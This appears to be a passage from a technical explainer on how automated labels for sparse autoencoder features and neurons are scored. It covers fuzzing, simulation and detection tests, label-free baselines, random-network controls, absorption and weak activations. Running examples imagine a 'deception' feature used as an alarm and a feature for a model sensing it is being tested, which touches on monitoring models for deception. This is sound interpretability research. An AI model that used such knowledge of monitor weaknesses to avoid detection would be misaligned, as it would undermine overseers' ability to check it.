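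Simulation requires a label to be more precise about tokens than fuzzing does. A label for web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to notice whether the marked tokens were part of a link, but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which pieces of the link would activate the feature.

Embedding scores depend on how closely a label's subject resembles a passage's. A label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation because the scorer correctly picked out the word "plus". It scored only 0.43 on embedding because a sentence about installation costs doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions. A label about verbs and prepositions of movement scored 0.74 on embedding but only 0.04 on simulation. Most of the passages mentioned movement, but the scorer picked out the wrong words in them.

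Fuzzing and simulation ranked 800 labels similarly, with a Spearman correlation (a comparison of rankings) of 0.75. The correlation between detection and simulation was 0.44.

### Costs and human ratings

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, mostly with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. They also had people rate 81 labels against 700 passages in total. The four-point rating scale ran from a label that is unrelated to the text up to one that fully describes the activations. The last column compares each test's ranking of the labels with the human ranking.

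| Score | What the scorer does | Cost per 100,000 features | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | judges marked tokens | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | predicts an activation for each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | judges whole passages | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | predicts the text with and without the label | no estimate | 0.34 |
| Embedding | compares vectors | $50 | 0.32 |

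Getting the lower price for simulation requires access to the scorer's probabilities for every token of its prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide. Without that access, the scorer has to write out its predictions token by token. Even cheap tests such as detection cost more than labeling. For a million features, detection costs $5,880, while writing the labels costs $200.

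With only 81 labels, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be chance, but the gap between those three and the other two probably isn't. People rated how well a label fit a given text, which doesn't show whether it would also fit texts that don't activate the feature.

The same study gives a sense of what counts as a good score. Randomly assigned labels had a median of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. Labels by Llama 3.1 70B had medians of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and labels that a person wrote for 100 features had medians of 0.75 and 0.74. On simulation, the person's labels scored higher than Llama's, with a median of 0.36 against 0.29. Scores also depend on the scorer, and the median on fuzzing fell from 0.76 to 0.70 when a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored the same labels.

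### How stable the scores are

If a score describes a feature's label, it should stay about the same when incidental details of the test change. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this in two models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. The closer it is to 1, the less the scores depend on those details.

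When they reworded the labels, the values on the two models were 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation, 0.82 and 0.93 for detection, and only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. When they instead drew new example passages from the same corpus, the values were low for every test: about zero on both models for simulation, 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. Overall, they judged detection the most stable test and fuzzing the least.

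That result casts doubt on fuzzing, which had agreed best with human ratings. The studies used different scorers, passages and models, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Fuzzing may separate clearly good labels from clearly bad ones but be too noisy to rank labels of similar quality. EleutherAI saw an early sign of trouble with fuzzing in 2024, when its scorer largely failed to recognize the passages with wrong marks.

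Average scores over many features changed much less than single features' scores, but a claim about a model's goals usually rests on one feature or a few. On simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features in one draw of passages overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance. A researcher who chose the best-scoring of several features labeled "deception" might well choose a different one after a new draw.

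Any score for a label of feature 7214, the invented feature that fires on liars' answers, would depend on which passages the test included. Suppose a detection test used 100 scenes in which the feature fires and 100 random passages in which it doesn't. If one random passage in 1,000 contained an accusation without a lie, or a lie without an accusation, only about one test in ten would include such a passage. The labels "deception" and "accusations in dialogue" would then get almost the same score, possibly a nearly perfect one. Both scores would be accurate, because they measure how well each label predicts when the feature fires on the chosen texts, and the two labels make the same predictions on these texts.

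## What can a high score fail to show?

Labels that score well can still be wrong about text the test leaves out. To measure how often this happens, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023) randomly sampled 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8 from OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons.

### Errors on texts the test leaves out

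Huang and colleagues treat a label as a set of strings. If the label is "years between 2000 and 2003", the neuron should fire on every string in that set and on nothing else. To check whether the neuron fires on everything the label covers, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one. To check whether it also fires on other text, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the label.

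The first check measures a label's precision (P), which averaged 0.64, and the second measures its recall (R), which averaged 0.50. The F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the F1 score was 0.00, so the real labels carried information. But a label's F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with its original simulation score.

To show how this can happen, Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5, because the neuron is silent on half of what the label describes. OpenAI's test used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the scorer gets them right. The error comes to light only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a fraction p of the excerpts in the corpus do, the chance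 of catching it is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With one such excerpt in 1,000, the chance is 0.5%, so 199 tests in 200 would miss the error. The chance is probably a little higher in real text, since a passage that mentions 2000 may well mention 2001 too. Huang and colleagues' own test avoids this problem by drawing strings from the label, so about half of them would be "2001".

Huang and colleagues found that the errors were often systematic. One neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed had no "on" before them. Another neuron had a label about small changes. When the researchers replaced adjectives with their opposites, such as "negligible" with "drastic" in a sentence about a pandemic's impact, the neuron fired about as strongly on the large changes as on the small ones. Among 100 labels whose neurons fired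 on text outside the label, at least six had this problem with opposites. If a feature labeled "deception" fired just as strongly on talk of honesty, it would support a very different claim about the model.

There are reasons not to apply these numbers to SAE features. Neurons are often polysemantic, and most of the firings outside the labels involved unrelated but coherent concepts, which is the problem SAEs are meant to reduce. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only to account for a neuron's strongest activity. This difference explains much of the low recall but less of the low precision, because GPT-3.5 wrote those sentences to contain exactly what the label describes.

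The correlation of −0.1 was measured on 300 labels that had all scored at least 0.8, which left little room for scores to vary. It suggests that the score is a poor guide to which of the best-scoring labels are accurate. It doesn't show whether a label scoring 0.8 is better than one scoring 0.2.

Some labels are also too vague to test precisely. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and one label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", does not make clear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their tests, but someone using the label has to choose one reading.

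### Scores that need no label

A scorer can also infer the right answers from how researchers built the test. Chen looked for such clues in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Each test has 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't, with marked tokens in all 25.

In a passage where the feature fires, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In a passage where it doesn't fire, the software marks arbitrary tokens. The number it marks is the average count of active tokens in the passages where the feature fires, rounded up. This is usually too many, since a token can be active without reaching the 30% threshold. If a feature's activations in a typical passage are 10, 2 and 1, that passage gets one mark, but a passage without the feature gets three.

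Across 500 randomly chosen features, passages with the feature had 1.9 marks on average and passages without it had 3.6. Chen wrote a rule that does not use the label or the text. It answers "no" when a passage has the number of marks that the software gives to passages without the feature, and "yes" otherwise. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

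Chen supplied the number that the rule looked for. Chen also tried a rule that doesn't need to be given the number, which answers "yes" unless a passage has the largest number of marks in its test. On 500 new features, this second rule scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests for features of a Gemma model, the results were too uncertain to show which did better.

How well such rules can do depends on how much the marks differ between the two kinds of passage. Let TV be the total variation distance between the two distributions of marks, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A rule that uses only the marks can reach a balanced accuracy of at most

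(1 + TV) / 2

If the distributions are the same, TV is 0 and every such rule performs at chance. This suggests drawing the marks for both kinds of passage from the same distribution. When Chen did this, the counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, but that of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Llama could have scored well by counting marks, but apparently it hadn't been doing so. Paulo and colleagues' control with randomly assigned labels also supports this. Those labels scored at chance, whereas a scorer that ignored labels would have given them the same scores as the real ones.

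The evidence is less clear for the other original scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The software had centered nearly all the passages on the token with the strongest activation, so the middle token was almost always marked when the feature fired. Gemini accepted such passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Llama's acceptance rate fell by only about 4 points, so the difficulty of judging unusual passages probably doesn't fully explain Gemini's drop. Chen couldn't rerun Gemini on the repaired tests because Google had retired the model.

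The position of the strongest activation matters even more for simulation. On about 50 of the features, always predicting activation on the middle token scored 0.720, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that read the labels scored 0.386. Chen then cut new, longer passages at random points, and guessing the middle token scored close to zero. On these passages, Llama scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with labels shuffled among the features. This lower score is much better evidence that the labels helped.

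Chen proposes reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label. The score counts as evidence about the label only if the scorer beats that rule with the real label and does not beat it with a shuffled one.

None of this shows that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong, since a giveaway that raises every score by a similar amount leaves the order the same. On 49 features, one scorer's scores on the stored passages and on the new ones had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test with rules fixed in advance didn't find that the giveaway had reordered the features. But when Chen planted a similar giveaway for half the features, the same test missed it in all 200 trials.

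### Random networks and random directions

Even when a scorer reads the label and the label is accurate, the feature may have little to do with anything the model learned. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had every weight matrix replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and others were the original models before any training. Llama 3.1 70B labeled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

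In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random networks can't have learned anything about language, but they still turn the same word into similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can produce a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues checked this with a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector. A word then had no consistent representation, and scores fell close to chance.

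One network had random weights but kept the trained model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. One of its features fired on the word "small" in all three of its top examples, and Llama labeled it as adjectives describing size, or nouns described in terms of their size. The examples show only a response to one word. The concept of size may have come entirely from Llama, but a reader of the label could easily conclude that the network had it.

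A simple measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each feature, let p_i be the share of its total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token i. The entropy

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

is 0 if the feature fires on a single token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In the random networks it tended to stay lower. Only the trained networks had features that fired on many different tokens and still had labels with high scores.

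This is reassuring for feature 7214. Liars' answers use many different words, so a feature that fires on them across 20 scenes isn't the kind that Heap and colleagues found in random networks. They also say SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that average label scores fail to show it. The scores don't always overlap, either. Bricken and colleagues had found that scores separated trained from random networks with one layer, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap in their smallest models than in their largest.

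Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, they fixed every decoder column at a random direction and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, each column could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 features per SAE and then judged which of 100 passages activated each feature. The second version averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. They summarize the random baselines as scoring 0.87 against 0.90.

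A cosine of 0.8 leaves more freedom than it seems to. If r is the random starting direction, the SAE can choose

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any unit vector at right angles to r. The finished column can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So this version is only partly random.

The version with fully fixed columns doesn't have that loophole, but its encoder still learns, and the encoder determines when a feature fires. Labels describe when a feature fires, so it isn't surprising that they still score well with a random decoder. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values and trained the decoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

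These results show that a label's score gives almost no information about the decoder column, the direction researchers add to the activations when they steer. Two features could fire on the same texts and share a label and a score, yet push the model in quite different directions. It would be wrong to conclude from these results that any random feature gets a good label.

Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe on neurons in GPT-2 XL to recognize the strings that fit a label. The probe's F1 score was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose labels were similar to the one under test, and 0.69 with 16 neurons chosen at random from a layer. Information about a concept can be spread so widely that predicting the concept well doesn't identify the neurons that represent it.

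### Settings that outweigh the SAE

Researchers often use average label scores to argue that one SAE design is better than another. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the settings of the test matter more than the design. For simulation on Pythia-160M, they estimated that the random draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the SAE design for less than 7%. On Apertus-8B, the design's share was largest for detection, at 11%, compared with 50% for the corpus.

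The small share of the variation in scores that comes from SAE design isn't necessarily a fault in the scores, because the three designs compared may be about equally easy to label. Some effects of the corpus are also reasonable, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both general collections of text, and the ten features with the best simulation scores on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict.

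In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE on Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds. The average label score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The average can be this stable even when the scores of individual features are noisy, because their errors cancel in an average. If a new draw moved each feature's score by about 0.1 at random, the average over 625 features would move by only about 0.1 / √625, or 0.004.

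A label score can have a stable average and still not distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, with three training runs for each, and tracked 34 measures of quality. Only seven reliably showed differences between variants that stood out from the variation between training runs, and the label score wasn't one of them. He also couldn't check label scores against known features, because the artificial data with known features contains no language for labels to describe.

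Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that anyone who relies on particular features repeat the scoring with several draws, and trust a list of top features only if the lists from different draws overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. Their evidence comes from one scorer and one layer in each of two models, with between 100 and 267 features per condition, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Choosing features by their effect on the model's predictions instead of by label score also has problems. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a separate training run.

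### One label for many features

A label can be accurate and still fail to identify its feature, because it fits other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. He examined 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labeled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 593 of them (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", was given to 101 features.

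Entropy gives a measure of how much the labels leave open. Identifying one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits, which is 9.50 for 722 features. Suppose a label a belongs to n_a features. Someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n_a bits to tell which feature it is. Averaged over all features, the remaining uncertainty is

H(F | A) = Σ_a (n_a / N) log₂ n_a = 2.85 bits

The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for (101/722) × log₂ 101 = 0.93 of those bits, or about a third.

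These figures depend on which features Marks and colleagues chose to label. The most common labels are nearly all about singular and plural nouns and verbs, so a random sample of 722 features would probably contain fewer duplicates. A full dictionary might contain more, because it has many more features. Some shared labels are also harmless, because a network can carry the same information through several layers, and separate SAEs trained on those layers may each have a feature for it.

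The people who wrote the labels often noticed differences between features with the same label but left them out. In their separate notes, they describe various "plural nouns" features as firing in algebra, in scientific text or in several languages. This may matter little for grammar, but if 20 features in a model shared the label "deception", and some fired on crime novels and others on security advice, then "the deception feature was active" would leave out most of what a reader needs to know.

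McCann expects collisions to be at least as common among machine-written labels, but he hasn't measured this. The human labels averaged three words, while some pipelines allow 20. Longer labels have room for more detail, so exact duplicates may be rarer among machine labels, even if many of those labels mean nearly the same thing.

Detection can't show that features share a label, because it compares the label with one feature's firings at a time. Two features with the same label that fire on the same test passages get the same score. McCann's easiest correction divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. If 101 features shared a "plural nouns" label that scored 0.95, its score would drop to about 0.009. That seems too harsh for an accurate description, and changing one word in the label would avoid the penalty.

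His other proposal, the discrimination score, tests whether a label separates a feature from its closest neighbors:

1. For feature f, find the k other features whose firings overlap most with its own.
2. For each neighbor g, collect pairs of texts. Feature f fires on one text, t⁺, but g doesn't. Feature g fires on the other, t⁻, but f doesn't.
3. Give a language model the label E(f) and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text. Write its answers as J(t⁺, E(f)) and J(t⁻, E(f)).
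4. Count the share of pairs in which J(t⁺, E(f)) is larger than J(t⁻, E(f)), and average over the neighbors.

A score near 0.5 means the label doesn't help distinguish the feature from its neighbors. With eight neighbors and four pairs each, the language model judges 64 texts per feature. That is fewer than the 100 passages in Paulo and colleagues' cost estimates, though finding the neighbors takes extra computation. McCann has proposed the score but not yet tried it on real features.

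For feature 7214, the search could automatically find test cases like the con artist and the broken vase, which were chosen by hand. Suppose that 7214 tracks deception and its closest neighbor tracks accusations. The search would look for texts on which only one of them fires, such as a con artist lying to a trusting victim and a brother admitting that he broke a vase. A language model given the label "deception" should correctly rate the con artist text higher, but with the label "accusations in dialogue" it should rate the vase text higher, which would be scored as wrong.

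The discrimination score would probably not distinguish the label "deception" from the label "the model is deceiving", because the texts used to compute it come from an ordinary corpus, which contains no examples of the model deceiving someone.

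## What do a feature's weaker activations show that its strongest ones hide?

If a feature fires 10,000 times in a corpus, its 20 strongest examples are 0.2% of its activations. A label based on those 20 can fit all of them but few of the other 9,980, most of which are in the tail of weaker activations. Researchers had reason to worry about this before language models were used to write labels.

### One neuron, three patterns

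Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a Google model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked what a song meant. Those from Wikipedia gave the date of an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In those from online novels, someone took an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each dataset suggested a clear label, but the three labels were unrelated.

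Neuron 221 was typical. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They trace this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. The ten sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. People's readiness to see patterns explains only a little of the effect. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, compared with 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons and 27 of 33 for random directions.

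Pooling the datasets wouldn't have solved the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared two datasets on the same neuron, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other. A pooled top-ten list would then have come entirely from one dataset, and the other dataset's pattern would have appeared among the weaker activations.

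Bolukbasi and colleagues got a more reliable picture by looking at the whole range of activations. They sorted each dataset's sentences into fifths by activation and counted common words in each fifth. Within a single dataset, the word's count rose or fell steadily across the fifths for about a quarter of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Some neurons do track something general, but their top ten sentences don't reliably show what it is.

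### Labels from the top and labels from the whole range

This should affect SAE features less than BERT's neurons, since SAEs are meant to separate meanings. Paulo and colleagues used more than 500 features to test how much the choice of examples still matters. They had the explainer write labels from the strongest examples, from a random sample of all firings, or from an equal number of examples from each decile (tenth) of the feature's firings, ranked by strength. They then tested each label on 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each decile, and 100 that don't.

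Labels from the strongest examples were the most accurate on passages where the feature is inactive, but their accuracy on activating passages fell steadily toward the lower deciles. The other labels also lost accuracy there, but less. The advantage on inactive passages partly offset the larger loss on weak activations, so the overall scores were close. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for labels from top examples and 0.77 for labels from all deciles, and the detection scores were 0.72 and 0.74. A test that used only strong activations would not have shown the loss in the lower deciles.

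A label based only on a feature's strongest activations can miss part of what the feature responds to. An explainer that saw one feature's strongest examples wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. When it saw a sample from the whole range of activations, its label also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrower one. A reader of the narrower label would attribute a concept of protection to the model, but the weaker activations suggest that the feature responds at least partly to a string of letters.

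For another feature, the broader sample made the label worse. The label written from the strongest examples was about food and leftovers, and it scored 0.89 on detection. The label written from the whole range of activations was a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54, barely above chance. If the test drew on every decile here too, many of the weaker examples must also involve food, and the explainer missed the pattern. A vague label is therefore poor evidence that the feature itself is vague.

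A label that is accurate for the whole range may also be hard to score. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that weaker activations made up over 98% of all activations in an SAE on Gemma 2 2B and looked much noisier than the top examples. They asked interpretability researchers to write labels that took the weaker activations into account. On 27 features, the researchers' labels averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for labels from Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. For one feature, the automatic label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human label that added "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%.

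Adding two phrases shouldn't make the original one harder to recognize, so the scorer, a small Claude model, was probably at fault in that case. The shorter label's high score also suggests that few test passages contained the other two phrases. In other cases, the human labels may have been worse. But if scorers do handle qualifications poorly, selecting labels by score will favor those that leave out the weaker activations.

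### An alarm on feature 7214

Suppose feature 7214 is labeled "deception" and fires in 10,000 passages, and its strongest examples show liars answering accusations. Someone divides the passages into deciles by activation strength, reads a sample from each, and finds that 90% of the passages in the top decile are about deception, but only 20% of those in the other nine are.

| Firings | Total | About deception | About something else |
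|---|---|---|---|
| Top decile | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Other nine deciles | 9,000 | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,700 | 7,300 |

Only 27% of the firings fit the label, so an alarm that went off whenever the feature fired would be wrong 73% of the time. An alarm that went off only for activations in the top decile would be right 90% of the time, but it would catch only 900 of the 2,700 firings that fit, or a third.

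A label's score would depend heavily on which of these firings the test included. If the scorer made no mistakes and none of the silent passages were about deception, the label's balanced accuracy would be (0.90 + 1) / 2 = 0.95 when all the activating passages came from the top decile. It would be (0.27 + 1) / 2, or about 0.64, when they came equally from all ten deciles.

### Several meanings in one feature

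The 7,200 weak firings that don't fit "deception" might have a theme of their own. If most of them came from descriptions of magic tricks, feature 7214 would need a second label. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues developed a method for finding such themes, which they describe in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025). It has three steps:

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation.
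2. Sort them into five clusters of similar text.
3. Have a language model label each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts.

The feature probably has one meaning if the five labels are alike and several if they differ. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

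To score a label, Kopf and colleagues generated text that fits it and checked whether the neuron was more active on that text than on ordinary text. A score of 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, while OpenAI's single labels averaged 0.64. That comparison favors PRISM because only the best of its five labels counts. When the researchers assigned labels from other neurons at random, the best of five still averaged 0.65, so the fairer comparison is 0.85 against 0.65, which is a clear improvement.

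PRISM did much worse on SAE features, where the best of five labels averaged 0.57 for GPT-2 small and 0.54 for a Gemma model. The sampling may be part of the reason. The excerpts are 512 tokens long, so a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 is active in at most 0.5% of them, and at least half of the top 1% would contain no firing. For a common feature, the top 1% leaves out the weaker activations. To find a second theme in feature 7214's weak firings, a researcher would have to cluster examples from the lower deciles.

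Weak activations that don't fit the label can have other causes. Templeton and colleagues found that even four Claude 3 Sonnet features they had picked for being easy to interpret became less specific at lower strengths. They suggest that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present. A feature may also respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Other possible causes are interference between features, an SAE that separates features imperfectly, and a slightly wrong label whose errors show up mostly at low strengths.

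### Silence on texts that fit the label

A feature can also fail to fire on texts that fit its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. A bad label could make a feature look insensitive, so their test doesn't use labels. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. When they also included an automatic label in the prompt in early trials, the new texts activated the feature less often. They think some of the labels were too general.

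They measured 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and most did well. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but these figures don't support that.

The true share could be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that often stopped firing when the text around them was cut. This removed about 79% of the sampled features. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 in those with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

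The generated texts could have failed to activate a feature because they didn't resemble the originals. To check this, human raters compared 62 failed texts with excerpts that did activate the feature. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of genuine excerpts, so the failures mostly come from the features rather than from poor imitation.

Poor sensitivity would make the alarm on feature 7214 less useful than it appears in the table. If the feature fires on only 60% of passages about deception, its 2,700 correct firings mean there are 4,500 such passages in total. The alarm on the top decile would catch 900 of them, which is a fifth of the total instead of a third.

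### Absorption

One known cause of these silences is absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that the sparsity penalty encourages it. Take a feature for words that start with S and a feature for the word "short". Let a be the direction for starting with S and b the direction for whatever else is particular to "short". Suppose that both have length 1 and are at right angles, so that the activation vector for "short" is

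x = a + b

An SAE with one feature for a and one for b can rebuild x by activating both at strength 1. Under the loss from the first section, the penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. The SAE could instead give the "short" feature the direction a + b, which has length √2, and leave the "starts with S" feature off. This rebuilds x equally well, but the penalty is only √2 λ, about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short".

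Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an SAE trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature, active on 5% of inputs, occurred only together with another, active on 25%. The SAE's version of the more common feature no longer activated when the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing the common feature.

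The same thing happened in an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 fired on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", where feature 1085 fired instead. The researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated the active features one at a time. Ablating 1085 hurt the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from 1085, ablating the feature had almost no effect, so 1085 had been supplying the information about the letter.

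Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. They think they undercounted it, because their measure excludes cases in which several features together replace the general one or the general one still fires weakly. Those weak firings could account for some of the correct activations in a feature's tail. For example, a clear case of lying might activate feature 7214 only weakly because a more specific feature has partly absorbed it.

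If a separate feature for financial fraud had absorbed part of "deception", feature 7214 could stay inactive throughout a description of a fraud, so its inactivity would not show that deception was absent. Its top examples would not reveal this gap, because they include only texts on which it activates.

### Telling the causes apart

A researcher could investigate the activations that don't fit the label "deception" by reading 100 examples from the lower deciles. Many descriptions of magic tricks would suggest that the feature has a second meaning. White lies, bluffs and exaggerations would suggest that it responds weakly to milder forms of deception. If the examples seemed to have nothing in common, the cause might be interference, or a pattern that the researcher had missed, as the explainer missed the food theme.

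Finding out why feature 7214 fails to activate on some lies requires new texts that keep everything the top examples share, including the accusation. If it doesn't activate on a lie that nobody challenges, like the con artist's, that might only mean that "accusations in dialogue" is the right label. Poor sensitivity would be the better explanation if the feature didn't activate on texts with both a lie and an accusation.

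The researcher could then check for absorption by looking for another feature that fires on the texts where 7214 doesn't, and ablating it. This is harder for deception than for spelling. Chanin and colleagues could measure the effect of ablation because each word has a known first letter, and they had trained a probe on labeled words to find the direction for each letter. There is no equally simple question for testing whether ablation has removed the model's information about a lie.

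### Do weak activations matter to the output?

Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about a feature's weakest activations, which they expect to mean little. They found that zeroing activations below a threshold made features more specific without increasing reconstruction error much. They also argue that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behavior. This is plausible because an activation of 1 moves the reconstructed vector only a tenth as far as an activation of 10.

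On this view, counting firings makes feature 7214 look worse than it is. Suppose its activations average 10 in the top decile and 1 in the rest, whether or not they fit the label. They then total 1,000 × 10 + 9,000 × 1 = 19,000. Only 27% of the firings are about deception, but those contribute 900 × 10 + 1,800 × 1 = 10,800, or 57% of the total.

The nine lower deciles still contribute 9,000 of the 19,000, or 47%, so their combined effect could be considerable even if each activation does little. A small reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee a small change in the output, because the model may be more sensitive to some directions than to others. A better test would set only the weak activations to zero and compare the model's predictions before and after.

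Setting a minimum activation threshold may also fail to remove the noise among weak activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne studied an SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection, which already sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, and still found the remaining weak activations noisy.

Some weak activations carry information. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for transit infrastructure, such as tunnels and bridges, fired weakly on instructions about which holes to pass mechanical parts through. This is a looser version of the same idea, and a researcher who discarded activations below a threshold could miss it. The loss would be more serious if activation strength reflects confidence. A feature for "someone is testing me" might then fire weakly when the model represents a test as possible but unlikely, and the researcher would miss those cases too.

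## Does testing a label by intervention show what the feature does?

A feature can carry information that the model never uses. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a model's activations consist of two numbers that are always equal, and its output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. A label for the first number could still get a perfect score on simulation, detection and fuzzing, because those tests only compare the label with the activations.

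Huang and colleagues describe such information as encoded but not used. A model that reads novels will probably encode that a character is lying, but that information may not affect anything the model writes. Most claims about a model's behavior depend on whether it does. To find out, researchers have to change the feature's activation and see whether the output changes.

### Replacing activations with a label's predictions

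When Bills and colleagues introduced simulation, they also proposed a stricter test called ablation scoring. In this test, the researchers replace a neuron's true activations with the scorer's predicted ones, run the model, and measure how much its next-token probabilities change.

This requires a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

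KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

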